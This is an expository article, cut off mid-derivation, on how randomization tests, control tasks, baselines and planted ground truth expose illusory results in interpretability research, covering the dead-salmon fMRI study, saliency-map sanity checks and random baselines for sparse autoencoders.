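# Checks that exposed illusory progress in interpretability and alignment research, and which of them can be automated

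## How a false result comes to look like progress

Interpretability research tries to work out how neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, arrive at their outputs. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In both fields, some results that many people accepted as advances disappeared or shrank sharply once somebody ran a fair check. Often the same kind of evidence would have appeared even if the claim were false, so such *illusory progress* need not involve fraud or a bug. Researchers have exposed it by comparing a trained model with a random one, testing whether a method can learn meaningless labels, comparing the method with simpler ones, trying it on a practical task, attacking it with knowledge of how it works, and planting an answer for it to find.

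The problem is older than AI, and a well-known case comes from brain imaging.

### A dead fish in a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analyst tests each voxel for a change in signal while the subject performs a task. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran this procedure on a dead salmon (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations, with rests in between, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. When they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during the rests, a cluster of voxels in the brain cavity and a smaller region in the spinal column passed the test.

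The fish's "activity" was a *false positive*, a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. The analysis used a threshold of p < 0.001, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes as the usual standard in early fMRI work. Pure noise passes this threshold about one time in a thousand, and a typical scan contains 130,000 voxels, so about 130 voxels should pass from noise alone.

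Statistical corrections for this limit either the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the scan or the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. When Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds, no active voxels remained at the 5% level, or even at 25%. Every major fMRI software package already offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* didn't use them, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did.

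After correction for multiple comparisons, the salmon analysis correctly found no brain activity in the dead fish. People often cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, trace that misreading to the salmon paper's only figure, which shows the clusters before correction; the corrected result appears only in the text. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a strict check can make a sound result look like a failure. When some 70 teams analysed the same set of human scans, their maps seemed to disagree badly after each team had hidden everything below its threshold, but most of the full maps looked much alike.

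### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step.

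Suppose a network reads film reviews, and a researcher wants to know how it handles sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. Several tools are on offer:

- A *saliency map* is a picture marking which parts of the input, here words, supposedly drove the output.
- A *probe* is a small classifier that the researcher trains to read a property, here sentiment, from the network's activations.
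- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, which the researcher trains to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a *latent*. The hope is that a latent stands for one concept, such as praise for an actor.
- *Steering* means altering the activations while the model runs, in order to change its output. If pushing them in a certain direction makes the model's text more flattering, the direction probably has something to do with praise.

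To judge any of these, researchers usually start with a *held-out test*, which scores a method on examples not used to train it. Cross-validation repeats the test with a different part of the data held out each time. A *baseline* is a method for the same task that is simpler or needs less computation. For film reviews, one baseline would be counting words like "awful".

A label on a latent or any other component is a guess about what it does. Sharkey and colleagues advise treating all such descriptions as hypotheses until someone has thoroughly validated them.

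### The same mistake with an untrained language model

In December 2025, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues described an AI counterpart of the dead salmon in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They took BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and set all its weights at random, as developers do before training, so the network had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence at each layer, and ran two ordinary analyses. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe also reached non-trivial accuracy under cross-validation.

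These two findings went wrong in different ways. The correlations repeat the salmon error, because they came from testing many components and layers, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the probe passed a held-out test. Even with random weights, a model produces different activations for reviews that use different words, and a probe can learn which patterns go with praise. So the probe does predict sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned to represent sentiment. A correction for multiple tests would not catch that mistake.

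A *null model* would. This is a version of the system that lacks the claimed property but otherwise resembles the original, so that researchers can compare the two. Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test:

1. Run the interpretability method on the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomize the weights, keep the architecture, and run the same method again. Do this B times.
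3. Count how many of the B random networks score at least as high as the trained one.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1). A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one.

Random weights are one choice of null model. Shuffling the labels is another, and so is applying a random rotation to the activations.

With 1,000 review sentences and 20 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the new test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. In a second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The middle layers passed the test, though with much smaller effects than a comparison with guessing had suggested. The third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small open language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. Its null models kept the trained embeddings,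 the vectors that first represent each word or word fragment, and randomized the layers above. The embeddings alone carried some geographic information, but the final layers of the trained model still did better than the random ones.

The test is coarse with only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, and one random network that matches the trained one raises it to 0.095. The sentiment result therefore does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

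Méloux and colleagues collect reports of similar problems beyond probes, in saliency maps and in methods that search for algorithms inside a network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports the same problem with SAEs. The misleading results all lacked a comparison with random networks. A score of 70% would look impressive next to the 50% expected from a coin toss, but it would mean very little if random networks also scored 70%. Saliency maps are worse in one respect, because a viewer who knows which words matter will find a map that highlights them convincing, however the map was produced.

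### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar", and most of their paper is about what should come after it. They propose to treat an interpretability method as a statistical estimator, a procedure that takes limited data and returns a guess at an unknown quantity. The explanation is the guess. To make it well defined, the researcher has to fix three things:

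- the questions that the explanation should answer, which may include what the network would do if someone changed a particular activation;
- the kinds of explanation allowed, such as a linear probe or a small part of the network;
- a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth.

The expected error of an explanation e, L(e), is the average of D(the network's true answer, e's answer) over those questions. The best explanation has the lowest L(e). Because the researcher sees only a sample of questions and inputs, they should report a range of explanations that fit, similar to a confidence interval. They should also test the favoured explanation against specific rival accounts of the computation.

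The probe's accuracy on the random network was a fair estimate of how well a classifier can read sentiment from the activations, but the tempting claim was about a different quantity.

A deeper difficulty is that several explanations can fit the same data equally well. Statisticians call a problem *identifiable* when enough data would single out one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every *circuit*, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections that links input to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 consistent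 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. That makes roughly 45,500 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

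These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so the counts do not apply there. But in the experiments, larger networks had more circuit-based explanations. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

Asking better questions can also help rule out false explanations. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, A and B, either of which is enough to produce some behaviour. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the behaviour. Under the A-only explanation, disabling A alone should stop the behaviour, but the real network continues through B. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues show that adding such single-component interventions to the set of questions makes this case identifiable.

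Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. On the pragmatic view, which both papers discuss and the salmon paper adopts, explanations are tools for predicting and controlling a model, so two that work equally well can both be acceptable. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who claims to have found the actual mechanism inside a model cannot use this defence.

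### Which check could refute which claim

The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. Three of the checks in the table need defining. A *control task* trains a probe on arbitrary labels, which the model cannot have represented, so the probe can learn them only by memorizing. An *adaptive attack* is an attack designed with knowledge of the specific defence it is meant to defeat. *Planted ground truth* is a known answer that researchers build into data or a model so that they can mark a method's output right or wrong.

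| Claim | Check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "The explanation reflects what the model learned" | Randomization test | The method gives much the same explanation, or as high a score, on a random network |
| "The model encodes X" | Control task | The probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels |
| "The method is useful" | Strong simple baseline, on a practical task | A cheaper method does the job as well or better |
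| "The defence holds" | Adaptive attack | An attacker who knows the defence gets through |
| "The method finds the true mechanism" | Planted ground truth | The method misses the known answer or reports a different one |

A claim can pass a check and still be false. For example, a probe can beat both the random networks and the control task even though the model does not use the information the probe reads.

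All of these are *established checks*, meaning published procedures that a researcher can apply to a new result without inventing anything. Some false claims would pass every established check, so somebody has to devise a *new test* to expose them.

That difference matters more now that AI agents, sometimes called automated alignment researchers, produce alignment results faster than people can inspect them. Software may be able to run the established checks at the same pace, but errors that nobody has yet devised a test for would remain.

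## Randomizing the model to test saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps for trained image classifiers with maps for randomized ones, seven years before Méloux and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on BERT. Researchers had proposed many ways of drawing saliency maps, often guided by how convincing the pictures looked. Two popular methods drew almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

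Most of these methods start from the *gradient*, which measures how much the network's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Software computes it by backpropagation, working from the output back to the image. Along the way it passes many ReLUs, simple units that let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. The methods differ in what they do with the gradient:

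- *Plain gradients* are the gradient itself, drawn as a picture.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline, usually all black, to the real image. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- *Guided backpropagation* discards negative gradients at every ReLU, which makes for cleaner pictures.
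- *Grad-CAM* uses gradients to weight the outputs of a late layer, giving a coarse heat map.
- *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

### The two tests

The first test randomizes the network's weights:

1. Draw a saliency map for an image, using the trained network.
2. Replace weights with random numbers, keep the architecture, and draw the map again for the same image.
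3. Measure how similar the two maps are, and average over many images.

Step 2 has three versions. In the first, the researcher randomizes all the weights at once. In the second, *cascading randomization*, they randomize the top layer, the one nearest the output, then add one layer at a time down to the bottom, drawing a new map at each stage. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. In the third, the researcher randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

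The second test randomizes the training data. The researcher shuffles the labels, so a picture of a shoe may be labeled "shirt", and trains a new network with the same architecture on the shuffled data. The labels no longer follow a pattern, so the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the training labels, while its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

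The second test takes more resources than the first because it requires the training data and a full training run. Most of the later debate has been about the first test.

### Why the map should change

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-input model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights, (w₁, w₂).

Suppose the trained weights are (3, −1) and the image has two pixels with values (2, 4). The output is 3×2 − 1×4 = 2, and the gradient map is (3, −1). The first pixel has the larger effect, and brightening the second lowers the output. If we replace the weights with random ones, such as (−0.5, 2), the output becomes 7 and the map becomes (−0.5, 2), so the second pixel now has the larger effect. The model now computes a different function, so a map that stayed at (3, −1) would be wrong.

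An *edge detector* is a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. On two pixels with values 4 and 2, it could return their difference, 4 − 2 = 2. It would return 2 whatever the model's weights, because it never uses them, so its output doesn't explain the model. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that on photographs, its output looks strikingly like a guided backpropagation map. Viewers expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so a map that shows the outline is easy to believe.

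A gradient × input map depends only partly on the model's weights. In the example, randomizing the weights changes the map from (6, −4) to (−1, 8). But a black pixel has value 0, so it scores 0 under any weights, and that part of the map depends only on the image.

### How to measure similarity

Adebayo and colleagues used three kinds of measure:

- *Spearman rank correlation* puts the pixels of each map in order of importance and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones.
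- The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, on their average values and on whether they vary together.
- The *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG) records which way the edges run in each small cell of a map. The score is the correlation between the two maps' records.

Comparing random noise with gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs showed what a low score looks like. Every measure was within 0.002 of zero.

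Computing a rank correlation also requires deciding whether to keep the signs of the values. A pixel's value is positive if the pixel raises the score for the class and negative if it lowers it. Many pictures show only absolute values, so the maps (3, −1) and (−3, 1) look identical even though both pixels have opposite signs in the two maps.

This decision had already caused a dispute. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values and reported that maps from random and trained networks were similar for most of the methods. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that are typically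 nearly 80% black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients must give the black pixels a score of zero, and rank correlation counts the shared zeros as agreement. In a simulation, two random positive vectors with zeros in the same half of their positions had a correlation above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. The remaining correlation also came from the image, since multiplying a digit by each of two unrelated random vectors gives products with an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.

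*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore reports rank correlation both ways.

### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. For example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

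For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the maps after several more stages of randomization. Which correlation matters depends on how the map is used. The signed one has little relevance for someone looking at a map of absolute values.

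In the second test, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation map changed too this time, but for a network trained on random labels it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. A person checking by eye could easily have accepted that map.

The architecture is part of the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In an even patch of sky, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the edge appears in the saliency map even if the filter is random.

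*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found this problem in more methods, including several variants of *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. Some variants keep only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices pulls all starting scores towards the same direction. For example, take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and start from (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one multiplication the scores are (2, 1) and (1, 2). After three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), and the two maps look almost alike once the software rescales them for display.

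Sixt and colleagues saw this happen in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. One LRP variant gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Other researchers had used that variant to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores mix, was the only method in this family to pass.

### When the random map is also the right map

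Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the images used in the original tests could show whether it does. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should highlight that digit, but so will a map for a random network that merely responds to bright pixels. The two maps then agree, so their agreement can't be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the centre, could cause the same problem.

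So they built tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's map:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
- They added a shape, such as a rectangle, to some digit images. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

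Guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on all three. For the espresso and the baboon, a random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso, the picture that determined the label.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. But they knew in advance which part of the image the map should highlight, so they had less room for wishful reading. Their result rules out the strongest criticism of guided backpropagation, that its maps never depend on what a model has learned. It doesn't answer the criticism of the bone X-ray map, which still looked the same with random weights.

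The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the first test on three networks that locate objects in photographs, using 15 images. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs, so the method discards nothing and behaves like plain gradients. It did badly on Faster R-CNN, where a checkerboard pattern in the maps raised SSIM even as the highlighted area moved.

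### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, first showed that cascading randomization gave results that conflicted with those of an occlusion test, which blurs the patches a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. According to their 2022 preprint, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and blurred up to 30 patches in each. Guided backpropagation did poorly under randomization, but it and several LRP variants clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients at occlusion. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their two main arguments can be checked independently.

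The first concerns SSIM. For a patch of maps A and B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is the average value in the patch, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero, so the second fraction is close to zero and so is the whole score. In this test a low score counts as a success. A "method" that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore do extremely well. Plain gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, which gives them an unearned advantage.

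The second argument is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the trained network in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a single unit with random weights. If one group of incoming signals is at least ten times stronger than another of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to the formula. Many modern networks also have *skip connections*, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, the class scores still correlated with the originals, and the map rightly stayed much the same.

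They conclude that the test can show whether randomization changes a map, but that researchers shouldn't use the size of the change to rank methods. They suggest that randomizing from the bottom up could avoid some of this problem, because it removes the strong early signals first.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One revision averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. The other, which they call the efficient version, drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

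score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before.

Here disorder is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when the values are spread evenly over many levels. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 order. Random maps still didn't always rank last. The maps from all ten methods changed at least a little, so all ten passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

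The test therefore supports narrower conclusions than its early users drew from it. If a map hardly changes on a task where the trained and random networks should rely on different things, it is probably unsafe for debugging the model. Passing is weak evidence, since noise passes too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, likewise treats both of the 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient. Good results on occlusion tests don't make up for a failure either. A method that highlights the main object will often find the pixels that matter in ordinary photographs, but it will mislead when the network has learned to rely on something else, such as the background.

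### Running the test by machine

For the first test, a program needs:

- the trained weights, and the code that defines the network and its random starting values;
- the code that draws the maps;
- a set of images;
- a similarity measure, and a threshold below which a map counts as changed.

Much of this is already routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a standard metric, and Quantus, an open-source library, includes the original version and both revisions by Hedström and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied the efficient version to classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

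Setting the threshold is harder to automate. Adebayo and colleagues judged their results from curves and pictures, without a fixed cut-off. Recent uses show how much the outcome depends on the settings. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used Quantus to test a method that explains how close a model places two items, such as a bee and a fly. The rank correlation was 0.02 when the program randomized every layer from the top through the fourth, but 0.92 when it randomized the fourth layer alone.

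The choice of similarity measure can matter just as much. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 to test a new variant of LRP. The maps from before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, which would be a clear failure, but their SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after randomization. Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. It tends to be high for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, the lists (5, 6) and (6, 5) score 0.98, although they rank the two pixels in opposite order. When the same check compared only the most important tenth of the image, the overlap was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

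A program could at least report several measures and compute what each would give by chance. Sundararajan and Taly, for example, got a correlation of 0.424 by replacing the gradients with random vectors, which takes almost no computation. A correlation of about 0.4 is therefore as low as anyone should expect for that method and those images.

People also chose whether to keep the signs, which layers to randomize first and which images to use. A program can try every combination of signs and layers, but choosing the images took more insight. Yona and Greenfeld had to notice that a digit on a black background gives the saliency maps of a trained network and a random one the same thing to highlight.

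## Testing sparse autoencoders against random networks and random features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to break a language model's activations into features that a person can name. As with saliency maps, the results often look convincing, so researchers have used random comparisons to test how strong that evidence is. They randomize either the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers, or part of the SAE while leaving the network unchanged.

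### What an SAE optimizes, and four ways to score it

The idea behind SAEs is the *superposition hypothesis*. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few are active at once. An activation vector x would then be a sum of a few such directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out how an SAE tries to recover them:

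1. An *encoder* turns x into a long list of latent activations, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc). The function f sets most of them to zero.
2. A *decoder* multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ.

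For example, an SAE whose dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct x = (2, 2) almost perfectly in two ways. It can use the first two directions, with activations of 2 and 2, or the third alone, with an activation of about 2.8. The activations sum to 4 in the first case and about 2.8 in the second, so the sparsity penalty favours the third direction, whether or not the network itself uses it.

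Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. A *TopK* SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input, and *BatchTopK* applies the limit across a batch of inputs. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent. *L0* is the number of latents active for a given input.

Researchers commonly judge the result by four scores:

- *Explained variance* is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.
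- The *auto-interpretability score* uses a language model twice. It first writes a description of a latent from passages that activate it strongly, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it.
- *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates examples with and without some concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on that latent alone. Some versions use the best five.
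- *Causal editing* changes latents and observes the model. In a test called RAVEL, a program replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

### SAEs trained on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* is the work of Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). They used models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

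- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each word's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice.

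They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments). They did this at every layer of the smaller models and at regular intervals in the larger ones. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe the latents and use the descriptions.

The randomized models' auto-interpretability scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. Explained variance followed a broadly similar pattern. Using ten times more training text didn't change these results in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it, and neither did other dictionary sizes in a third model. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with tiny dictionaries and k = 4. Explained variance dropped clearly, but the auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same.

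The noise control suggests a possible cause. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, as the random BERT did, and an SAE can pick out that pattern. Heap and colleagues also show that multiplying by random weights preserves sparse structure. If x = Dz for some sparse z, then Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same few components with new directions. In toy experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

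The latents of random networks captured real patterns, but mostly ones in the text. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise similarly. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

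One latent from a fully randomized Pythia-6.9B responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". But the language model used to explain latents described it as covering nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* explained the similar scores in much the same way. Single-token latents are the easiest to describe because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The commenter still considered the experiments a valid contribution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the gap between trained and random networks is large when the right answer has a formal definition, as it does for the position of pieces on a chessboard.

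Some scores cannot use a random network as a null model. A random network has not learned that Paris is in France, so nobody can test whether an edit makes it place Paris in Japan instead. Another common score measures how much worse a model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. It has the same problem, because a random network already predicts text badly.

### Freezing part of the SAE

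Korznikov and colleagues avoided this by keeping the trained network and limiting what the SAE could learn. They built three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
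- The *frozen encoder* fixes at random which patterns each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues got the idea for the soft-frozen version from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, explained variance had reached 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved. They thought an SAE might achieve most of its explained variance by making small adjustments to a very large random dictionary.

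They trained all the versions on 500 million tokens, with the same starting values, data order and settings. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
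| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the fully trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score. The best baseline scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and the table shows that neither matched the trained SAE on every score. All three baselines fell clearly short in probing with five latents, as Korznikov and colleagues point out.

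The gaps were wider at layer 19 of the same model. In probing with one latent, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 and the best baseline scored 0.758. For JumpReLU, the figures were 0.813 and 0.736.

### How much a gap of 0.03 means

The trained SAE scored 0.721 on probing, and the frozen decoder scored 0.692. If random guessing scores 0.5, these scores are 0.221 and 0.192 above chance, so the frozen decoder would have 87% of the trained SAE's advantage.

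But a probe that can choose the best of 73,728 latents will probably score above 0.5 even if all of them are random. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran sparse probing on a random projection with a matching L0, using three datasets, and it scored 0.744. That figure doesn't apply to other datasets, but it shows that the chance level can be far above 0.5. If it were 0.65 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained SAE would beat chance by 0.071 and the frozen decoder by 0.042, which is 59% as much. If it were 0.69, the frozen decoder would barely beat chance.

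The scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen decoder. The difference between one run of each therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.026² + 0.014²), or about 0.030, which is as large as the gap. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the frozen decoder would outperform the trained SAE in about one such comparison in six. A researcher would need around nine runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer runs, "no significant difference" is poor evidence that the two are equal.

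An accident in the experiments shows the chance level for causal editing. One frozen decoder, trained on Llama-3-8B, evidently collapsed, since it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 in probing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, probably because an edit with no effect never changes the targeted fact but leaves all the other facts alone, which averages to about 0.5.

Fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on Llama-3-8B and 0.51 at Gemma's layer 19. The baselines' scores were close to theirs, but this is weak evidence because even the trained SAEs could hardly edit anything there. At Gemma's layer 12, the trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder both scored above 0.7, so their similar scores are much stronger evidence.

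### How random the baselines are

Both decoder baselines have an encoder that was trained without constraints on 500 million tokens. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so it is not so surprising that these baselines had latents for recognizable concepts. The frozen encoder is a better null model for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

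The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to line up exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they describe the adjustments that training makes as vanishingly small. But a direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

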